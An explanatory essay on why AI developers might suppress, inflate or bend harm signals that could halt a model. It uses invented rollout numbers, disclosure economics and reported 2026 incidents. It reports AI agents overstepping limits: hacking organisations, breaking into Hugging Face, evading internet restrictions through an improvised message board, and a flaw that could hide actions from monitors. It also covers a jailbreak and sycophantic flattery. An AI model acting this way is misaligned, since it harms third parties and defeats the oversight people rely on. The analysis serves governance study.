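# Incentives to suppress, inflate or manipulate harm signals that could halt an AI model

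## How reports of harm can stop an AI model

A harm signal is information that suggests a product may be causing harm and warrants investigation, but does not prove it. Drug regulators have worked with such signals for decades, because a trial on a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in fifty thousand. Tests of AI models before release also tend to miss rare harms. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and they favoured systems for collecting reports of harm after release.

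Reports of harm become commercially valuable once someone can use them to take a model off the market. The developer loses revenue during a halt, a rival may gain the developer's customers, and people suing the developer may get a stronger case. So the developer has a reason to reduce the number and severity of reports, and others have a reason to increase them.

One such halt happened in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users'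 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nobody had publicly named a victim.

### Where the signals come from

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists users, victims, outside individuals and organisations, companies and their employees among those who might report incidents. It also separates harm events, in which somebody is harmed, from near misses, in which somebody could have been. The Amazon finding was at most a near miss.

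Most of these reporters appear in the list of 2026 incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed records of 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Transluce, a research laboratory, described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website but did not confidently attribute them to any company. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that led the firm to stop the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

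Complaints from ordinary users are harder for outsiders to see because most go to the company. Wei and Heim note that since 2023 China has required providers of generative AI to open a channel for these complaints. The European Commission's AI Office has a complaint tool for the systems it supervises, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

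Each of these people sees only part of what happened. A developer's logs may contain the bad medical advice but not the hospital stay that followed, and the patient may never connect that stay to the advice. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but establishing whose software was responsible required OpenAI's records.

### An invented release

Suppose a developer releases a new chatbot to 1% of its users for a week, to 10% for another week, then to everyone. Its users hold 100 million sessions a week in total, so the three stages produce 1 million, 10 million and 100 million sessions a week. Before the launch, the developer writes down a halting rule, which states what evidence of harm pauses or ends a release. Here the release stops if there are more than two verified serious harms per million sessions in any week. "Serious" means death, hospital treatment or a large financial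 loss. "Verified" means that reviewers have confirmed that the harm happened and that the chatbot contributed to it.

Under this rule, the third verified harm stops the release at the 1% stage, the 21st at the 10% stage and the 201st once everyone has the chatbot.

A false alarm is a harm signal, or a halt, based on harm that the product did not cause. Suppose the reviewers verify three harms in the first week and the developer halts the model. A month later, it emerges that all three people had been using another company's chatbot. The three reports and the halt were all false alarms.

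Suppose the first week passes without incident and the release moves to 10%. The chatbot then contributes to 40 serious harms in 10 million sessions, or four per million, twice the limit. But 25 of the people affected never connect the injury with the chatbot, or tell nobody. The reviewers verify the other 15, so the measured rate is 1.5 per million, below the limit. The developer releases the chatbot to everyone, and the same true rate now means 400 serious harms a week. Missed harms are real harms that produce no signal, like these 25, or that produce a signal nobody acts on.

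The denominator of a harm rate is the number of sessions, which can mean uses, users or test runs. It is easy to overlook, but it affects the rate as much as the number of harms does. Thirty verified harms in 10 million sessions is a rate of three per million, which stops the release. If the developer also counts 10 million automated background requests from other software as sessions, the rate falls to 1.5 per million and the release continues, even though no harms have been hidden.

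Outsiders usually cannot calculate a rate of harm because they do not know how much an AI model is used. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents mixes up people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use, and that for most kinds of AI harm the figures on use either do not exist or are not public. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they estimated how many cases each entry stood for, the 2024 total stayed at two, and the 2025 total rose to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement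 by OpenAI about its users. The estimated total grew at least five-thousand-fold in a year because more people were using chatbots and a different sort of information had entered the database, not because chatbots had become that much more dangerous.

### Four points at which a signal can be bent

Before an injury can lead to a halt, people decide what counts as harm, who looks for it, when findings are passed on and who judges them. Someone with an interest in the outcome can influence any of these decisions to make a halt more or less likely, often without lying.

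The number of harms reported depends on how harm is defined. If the invented developer had written "death" instead of "death, hospital treatment or a large financial loss", most of its 40 harms would not have counted. Existing laws leave similar gaps. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, obliges some developers to report "serious incidents", but Mengesha and colleagues object that its definition excludes many harms that any common-sense reading would include. They describe California's reporting law, and the New York law that applies from 2027, as narrower still, because both cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or vague requirements can swamp a reporting system with poor data. Such requirements also suit anyone who wants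 a long list of complaints against a product.

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about definitions. Citing its own tests, Anthropic said that the bypass (or "jailbreak") gave attackers nothing new because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also conceded that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the technique. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would work on the standards with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A common scale would be an improvement, but these companies develop AI models themselves, and a severity score could one day stop one of their own releases.

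Someone then has to look for the harm. Anthropic learned of the three hacked organisations because its staff went back through the test records, and a developer that never does this will not find such incidents to disclose. An understaffed complaints desk can have the same effect as a decision to hide complaints. Examining one product closely but not its competitors has the opposite effect, because it makes that product look more harmful by comparison. Even when nobody intends to distort the record, the public databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. AI has no reporting coverage comparable to aviation's. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the regulator's reporting systems, with at least ten other systems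 adding to the main one.

Delay matters because a halting rule operates on a schedule. A user injured by the invented chatbot in the first week may complain in the second, and reviewers may not finish the case until the fourth, when everyone already has the product. The report is then accurate but too late to inform the decision to halt. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September 2026, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. Complainants can also manipulate timing. If they held back three genuine reports from three different months and submitted them together during the 1% week, they would stop the invented release.

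If a developer's staff decide whether its chatbot "contributed" to an injury, they can settle every doubtful case in the company's favour while believing they are being careful. Giving the decision to a government removes that conflict of interest, but the evidence may stay hidden. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It added that the same standard, applied to every developer, would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had a clear interest in making these objections. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

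### Two arrangements from medicine

Spontaneous reporting relies on doctors, patients, users or companies to send in reports of suspected harm. MedWatch, the US system for medicines, works this way, with different forms for different reporters. Gailmard and colleagues call such schemes passive because the authority does not look for harms itself. Whoever sets one up has to decide which events qualify, who may or must report them and by when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Because everyone who uses the product can report, the system can pick up harms too rare for any trial to detect. But a reporter needs only a suspicion, and the authority does not see how many people used the product unharmed. If few reports arrive, the product may be safe, or people may not have reported the harm. The AI Incident Database works in much the same way, but a private group runs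 it and no company has to contribute.

A data and safety monitoring board is a committee outside the sponsor, typically made up of doctors and statisticians, that sees a trial's interim results and can recommend stopping it. In many drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor's team do not know who is getting the drug. The board can see results by group while the trial is still running, so it can compare deaths among patients on the drug with deaths among the rest. Spontaneous reporting lacks both this comparison and a count of how many patients took the drug. The trial's plan normally sets out how large a difference should prompt a recommendation to stop, though the sponsor usually takes the final decision. Such a board would suit a staged release of an AI model fairly well, since 99% of users are still on the old model during the first week and can serve as the comparison.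 However, the board would depend on the developer for its data and could not compare injuries that never reach the developer's records.

### Who can halt a model today

The developer nearly always makes the decision to stop an AI model. OpenAI itself stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A developer can therefore stop without any harm signal. It can also continue after receiving one, unless a government intervenes.

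Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models (those usable for many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude), restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

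The Commission has started with its milder powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information, some of them about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. By October the EU had sent more than 30 requests, and the AI Office had about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. In the same article, four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. Regnier replies that they apply from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model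 in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The dispute matters because many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has barred from the EU market any system that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, which is the newest European power of this kind, and they don't have to count harms before acting.

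The United States has gained a similar power through export controls. The June directive was the first known American use of these controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It formally covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut down access worldwide because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. An executive order signed ten days earlier had set up government vetting of advanced models before release, but developers may decline to take part. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but that instruction does not in itself give it the power to halt a model. According to Gailmard and colleagues, some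 older agencies can recall particular products that contain AI, including the regulators of medicines, consumer protection and road safety. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless their safety improves to match.

Neither government has tied its power to a numerical threshold like the invented "two per million". Regnier spoke of acting "in extreme cases and where necessary", and Anthropic says the June letter did not explain what made the jailbreak serious enough. A developer or complainant who wants to sway such a decision therefore has to persuade an official rather than push a count above or below a threshold.

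## The case that developers will play down harm from their own models

An official who can halt a model still relies largely on what its developer finds and passes on. The argument that developers will play down harm requires only that a halt costs the company money and that the company holds most of the evidence, so it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. If either had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. The companies also test their own models and decide which failures matter and what the public should know, so an outsider cannot tell a developer with excellent safety practices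 from a mediocre one. Boeing, by contrast, is not the only judge of whether a plane with a structural problem is ready to fly, and a listed company cannot give itself a clean audit.

Freedman and Hadfield credit both companies for disclosing, but object to relying on the next company to do the same. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license outside experts to evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks acceptable. Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Freedman heads Fathom.org, which promotes independent verification, so he has an interest in this remedy. Their claim about discovery is a little too strong because, as they acknowledge, Hugging Face itself noticed the attack. The Anthropic incidents fit their argument better because they went undetected for months.

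Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, makes a similar case in *Trabajé en seguridad en OpenAI*, the Spanish version of a *New York Times* essay from September 2026. He praises the company for starting an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and publishing the findings, but says that OpenAI limited the investigation's scope and that important questions went unanswered. He wants companies to define in advance which incidents will bring in outsiders, and to disclose near misses as airlines do, so that the industry can learn without waiting for a tragedy.

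### What a developer saves by keeping quiet

Suppose a developer has evidence that would halt its model. Call the cost of the halt H, which covers lost revenue and customers who leave for a rival. A developer that reports the evidence pays H. If it hides the evidence, there is some chance, p, that outsiders find out, and it then pays H plus a penalty, F. On average, hiding costs p(H + F). A developer that cares only about money will hide the evidence when

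p(H + F) < H, or equivalently F < H(1 − p)/p.

If H is $100 million and p, the chance of discovery, is 10%, the penalty must exceed $900 million before reporting becomes the cheaper choice. If p is 50%, the penalty must exceed $100 million, and if p is 1%, it must exceed $9.9 billion.

Small penalties therefore work only when discovery is almost certain. California's frontier AI law sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If a halt would cost $100 million and discovery brought only the halt and a single $1 million fine, hiding the harm would pay on average unless the chance of discovery was above 99%.

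Competition makes H larger. Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, points out that a company that pauses falls behind competitors that don't. Two weeks offline can cost much more than two weeks' revenue if large customers switch to another model and stay with it.

### Suppressing a signal without lying

Concealment means knowingly withholding, delaying or mislabelling evidence of harm. It is risky because it can leave a record of false statements. But a developer can weaken a signal in many ways without saying anything false, and each also has an innocent explanation.

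The simplest way for a developer to play down harm is not to test for it. In 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and later admitted that it had not tested for "sycophancy", the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of an earlier essay by Adler, says such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. The cost therefore does not explain why OpenAI did not run one. It may have been an oversight, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to learn the result.

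A developer that does look for harm can end its study early. The invented chatbot from the previous section has a true rate of four serious harms per million sessions, twice its limit. If the harms occur independently, a study of a million sessions has only about a 2% chance of finding none, while a study that ends after 250,000 sessions has about a 37% chance. If the shorter study finds none, the developer can truthfully announce that it found no serious harm. Outsiders will struggle to establish whether the developer stopped because the budget ran out or because the results looked good.

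Developers have more room to play down harm through definitions, because they often write the definitions themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics said its high cyber rating required extra safeguards under the company's own rules. OpenAI replied that the rules' wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. According to Gallagher, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

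Relabelling changes what staff call an event without changing the definition. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, observes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the words "harm" or "incident". The records are useful, as McGregor says, but if a halting rule counts only "incidents", an injury filed as a bug will not count towards a halt.

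A developer can also set the threshold so high that the harm rate rarely exceeds it. If the invented chatbot's limit were five per million instead of two, reviewers could verify all 40 harms in 10 million sessions, or four per million, and the release would still go ahead. Developers have the same incentive to understate risk ratings. OpenAI had pledged to pause development of any model whose risk reached "critical", and after the Hugging Face attack several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that its models appeared to have reached that level. A company that has made such a pledge loses H if it agrees that a model's risk is "critical".

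A developer can reduce the cost of a halt almost to nothing by delaying it. For example, if it plans to replace its chatbot in eight weeks and spends nine weeks investigating a complaint, it can withdraw the old model after most customers have already left it. Even if the investigation is thorough and reaches the right conclusion, it comes too late to help the people injured in the meantime.

Confidentiality agreements make it less likely that the public learns of harm. A company can settle with an injured user on condition that the user stays silent, or forbid staff to discuss internal findings. These agreements also protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers, so their existence is weak evidence that a company is hiding harm. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according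 to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI did not say what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether it concerned harm.

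Finally, a developer can report how often a broad category of harm occurs without describing the cases. It could report that 0.0004% of the invented chatbot's sessions raised "a wellbeing concern". That would accurately describe 40 serious harms in 10 million sessions, but readers could not tell whether a "concern" was a suicide or poor sleep. When OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, Georgetown Law (2025) objected that the company had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates. OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable. Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual conversations, but it does not explain the lack of a stable definition.

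### Why liability makes knowledge costly

The calculation so far assumes that an honest report can hurt a developer only by causing a halt. Reports of harm can also lead to lawsuits, and McGregor thinks this is the main reason companies have not shared incidents in the eight years since he began work on his database. A person who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and can demand the company's internal records through what American lawyers call discovery. An engineer's frank account of what went wrong and why would help the company fix its product, but it would also help the claimant's lawyers.

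McGregor illustrates the risk with a verdict from March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction and ordered them to pay damages. About two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. Although the case did not concern AI models, McGregor sees courts starting to treat digital services as products that can be defective, and he points to a growing number of similar suits against OpenAI. A company that shares this view will expect one damaging document to hurt it in many lawsuits.

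If these damages are D, an honest report costs H + D, and the penalty needed to deter hiding rises to (H + D)(1 − p)/p. With D at $200 million and the other figures unchanged, the penalty must exceed $2.7 billion, three times as much as before.

A developer that never looks for harm has no findings to hide, so a penalty for concealment does not apply to it. If outsiders still have a 10% chance of discovering the harm, ignorance costs the developer 10% of H + D on average, or $30 million, compared with $300 million for an honest report. A larger penalty for concealment makes hiding less attractive but does not change the cost of ignorance, so it could persuade a developer to close its complaints desk instead of publishing what the desk finds. American courts can sometimes hold a company liable for dangers it should have known about, which narrows the gap. Removing the gap would take a law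 that requires developers to search for harm and keep records of what they find.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could well make products safer, but regulators and injured users would see fewer records, and a halting rule run by anyone outside the company depends on those records. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because companies already share data on software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. Psychological or medical harm to users, which exposes a company to more lawsuits, would come later.

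### Staff who believe the product is safe

With a launch date approaching, people inside an AI company may examine an ambiguous injury and conclude in good faith that the model did not cause it. This kind of motivated judgement is more likely than a deliberate comparison of p(H + F) with H, which few of them will ever make, and it can suppress as many signals as concealment does.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required a pause if a model crossed certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying this requirement created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He is not a neutral judge of that, but his admission about the pressure is credible because it does not help the company.

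David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after overseeing the safety reports for 12 model launches, makes a similar distinction between people and circumstances. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he thinks the company fails to take enough care as it sprints from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Adler believes that OpenAI wants its products to be safe.

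A slight bias in judgement can be enough to prevent a halt. Suppose the invented chatbot's reviewers receive 30 reports during the 10% stage, when the 21st verified harm stops the release. Eighteen are clear cases of harm and 12 are doubtful. Reviewers with no stake in the result might accept six of the doubtful ones, which makes 24 verified harms and stops the release. Reviewers who trust the product might accept only two and still be able to defend each decision. The total would then be 20, and the release would continue.

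Penalties do little to change this behaviour because people weigh a penalty only if they think they might incur it. If an executive thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot caused the injuries, and outsiders still have a 10% chance of discovering any real harm, the executive sees only a 0.5% chance of a penalty. With H at $100 million, the fine would have to exceed $19.9 billion to make reporting look cheaper, about 22 times the figure for an executive who knows that the harm is real.

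Proof is also harder to find. A prosecutor who suspects concealment can search for an email in which someone admits knowing the truth, but staff who convinced themselves will have recorded sincere reasons for doubting each report. The law could punish honest mistakes too, but staff would then have reason to report everything, and the regulator would receive many weak complaints. Freedman and Hadfield's remedy avoids the problem of intent by giving part of the judgement to people who lose nothing if the release stops. Gallagher warns that this will not achieve much if the developer still writes the standard, since an auditor can only check a company against existing rules.

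### Where the calculation may be wrong

The example assumes a 10% chance of discovery, but the real chance may be much higher because victims notice break-ins, journalists ask questions and employees talk. Suppose 50 people inside a company know about a harm and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one will is 64%, and the penalty needed to deter hiding falls from $900 million to about $57 million. If only five people know, the chance is just under 10%, about the same as in the example. A company can keep the group that small by limiting how many people see or investigate complaints.

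A halt may also cost the developer little. Anthropic's Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks of its shutdown in June 2026. If a short pause costs $5 million, a $45 million penalty on top of the pause is enough to cancel the gain from hiding harm, even at a 10% chance of discovery. This objection is strongest for a company whose customers will wait, and weaker where several rivals offer a similar model the same day.

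Being found out later may cost a developer far more than the fine. When people suspected OpenAI of knowing about an incident it hadn't disclosed, Elie Bakouch, an AI engineer who used to work at Hugging Face, told Common Dreams that the damage to trust from deliberate silence "would be very hard to recover from". Adler warns that a public backlash could lead to a complete ban on developing the technology. If discovery would cost the company another $1 billion in lost business, hiding the evidence would cost $110 million on average even without a fine, which is more than the $100 million cost of the halt.

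These are predictions, not measurements, of a scandal's effects. The company would also bear the loss, possibly years later, while a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch may decide whether to hide or report the harm.

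## The case that developers have reason enough to report harm

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks commercial pressure makes AI companies more careful. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, he wrote on X that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His main reason was that people will not use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for them) that ignore their wishes. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, as quoted in The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend. He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and said Meta had held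 back its agent, Muse, for several months to make it safer.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed a similar view at a conference the same day. He said that companies should pause if they notice a product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Both men were talking about building safe products, not about reporting unsafe ones to outsiders. But if customers pay more for safety, a developer with a safe model will want to prove it, and a developer that publishes nothing will seem to be hiding something.

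### Why silence can look like bad news

Buyers assume that a seller with good news would share it, so they treat silence as bad news. In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately showed that this suspicion can force sellers to disclose bad news even if no law requires it.

Suppose three developers sell rival chatbots. Chatbot A causes one serious harm per million sessions, B causes four (like the invented chatbot in earlier sections), and C causes seven. Customers would pay $100 a year for a harmless chatbot and $10 less for each harm per million sessions, so they value A at $90, B at $60 and C at $30. Customers know the three rates but not which chatbot has which. Each developer knows its own rate and can publish proof of it at no cost.

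If all three stay silent, customers will pay the average, $60, for any of the chatbots. A's developer can do better by publishing its proof and charging $90. Customers then know that the two silent developers sell B and C, so they will pay only $45 for either. B's developer can now raise its price from $45 to $60 by publishing. Customers can then work out that C is the worst chatbot, so they will pay $30 for it whether its developer publishes or not.

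Economists call this process unravelling. With more levels of quality, the seller with the best product discloses first, and the others follow until only the worst has not. This requires neither honest developers nor fines. An official deciding whether to halt a model could, like the customers, assume that a developer who won't reveal its harm rate has a bad one.

### Where the argument fails for AI

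In the example, customers know that every developer has measured its harm rate, but real customers don't know what an AI company has measured. Suppose there are 12 developers, four at each level, and half of those at each level have never measured their rate. The two A developers and two B developers that have measured theirs will publish the results. The other eight stay silent. Six of them have nothing to publish, and their chatbots are worth $60 on average. The other two are C developers hiding their results. Customers can't tell these eight apart, so they pay the average value of all eight chatbots, $52.50. Each C developer that hides its results therefore earns $22.50 more per customer than it would by publishing.

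The economist Ronald Dye made the general version of this point in 1985. Silence looks less suspicious when companies do less testing. If only one developer in ten had measured its rate, a C developer could stay silent and charge about $59. Unravelling therefore fails for the developers with the most harm to hide. OpenAI's failure to test ChatGPT for sycophancy in 2025 makes it believable that a company that publishes no results has none.

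A leak can restore some of the pressure to disclose. In early September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki. Outsiders then knew that the company had information it wasn't sharing. About two weeks later OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour by its models and promised more, according to The Standard (2026). The timing fits the theory, although OpenAI chose which six cases to publish and said they were not a full account.

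Grossman and Milgrom also assume that buyers can check whatever a seller discloses. If nobody can disprove a claim of one harm per million sessions, C's developer will make it. Customers will then ignore everyone's figures and pay $60 for each of the three chatbots, and A's developer won't be able to earn the extra $30 its safer product is worth.

AI companies' safety claims are often hard to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called it its most aligned model and cited an evaluation it had built itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model went beyond its authorised target in none of the cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran simulations in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, according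 to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right, since the tests were different, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's figure would have thought the new model safer than the institute's tests suggested.

Zuckerberg's answer is to use independent evaluators, which he calls "industry best practice" and says Meta already does in several areas. This would fix the weakness in the argument if the evaluators can see the relevant evidence and publish their findings.

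Another weakness is that customers may not care about harm to other people. Zuckerberg wrote that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while following someone else's instructions. If all the harm in the example fell on bystanders and customers ignored it, each chatbot would sell for $100 and no developer would earn more by publishing.

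Liability would then have to supply the incentive, and it can be expensive. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. A company that expects such a bill has good reason to make its products safer but, as McGregor argues, it also has a reason not to keep records of the harm it finds.

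### What only the developer can see

Another argument for trusting developers is that only they have the logs and the expertise to notice a problem quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

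This halting rule is strict because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A regulator could not apply it without live access to OpenAI's systems. It also takes a lot of computing, as OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

An outsider could easily have missed the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records. They involved only six of the runs it reviewed, so an inspector who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

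But a company can have the evidence without understanding it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, and the attack on Hugging Face began days later. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as its models later showed.

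Outsiders sometimes find problems the developer missed. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

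### The voluntary halts of 2026

The best evidence for Zuckerberg's view is that developers repeatedly stopped work in 2026 without a government order. A halt is stronger evidence if outsiders did not yet know about the problem, because the company could have continued without being questioned about it.

OpenAI's summer pause is mixed evidence. In August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned training run. One reason it gave was the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models. The other was preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, which outsiders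 could not have known from the attack. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence about Astra makes that plausible, but nobody can tell whether it would have led to a pause on its own. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its monitoring and isolate its test systems, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

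Much of what prompted Anthropic's pause was also public. The company had disclosed the three break-ins on 30 July, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic could not have kept the second incident secret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, cites both. The company had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and some of the riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks. It had also briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests. By the time it announced these pauses, the outside evaluations had resumed, and so had most of the training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber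 incidents* reports that Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR.

OpenAI's second training pause is better evidence, because the company detected the problem itself. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline got round its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that response was much slower than the company's 30-minute rule requires. OpenAI then paused training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools, and reported the incident on 25 September. It had its own agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune reported the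 restart in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

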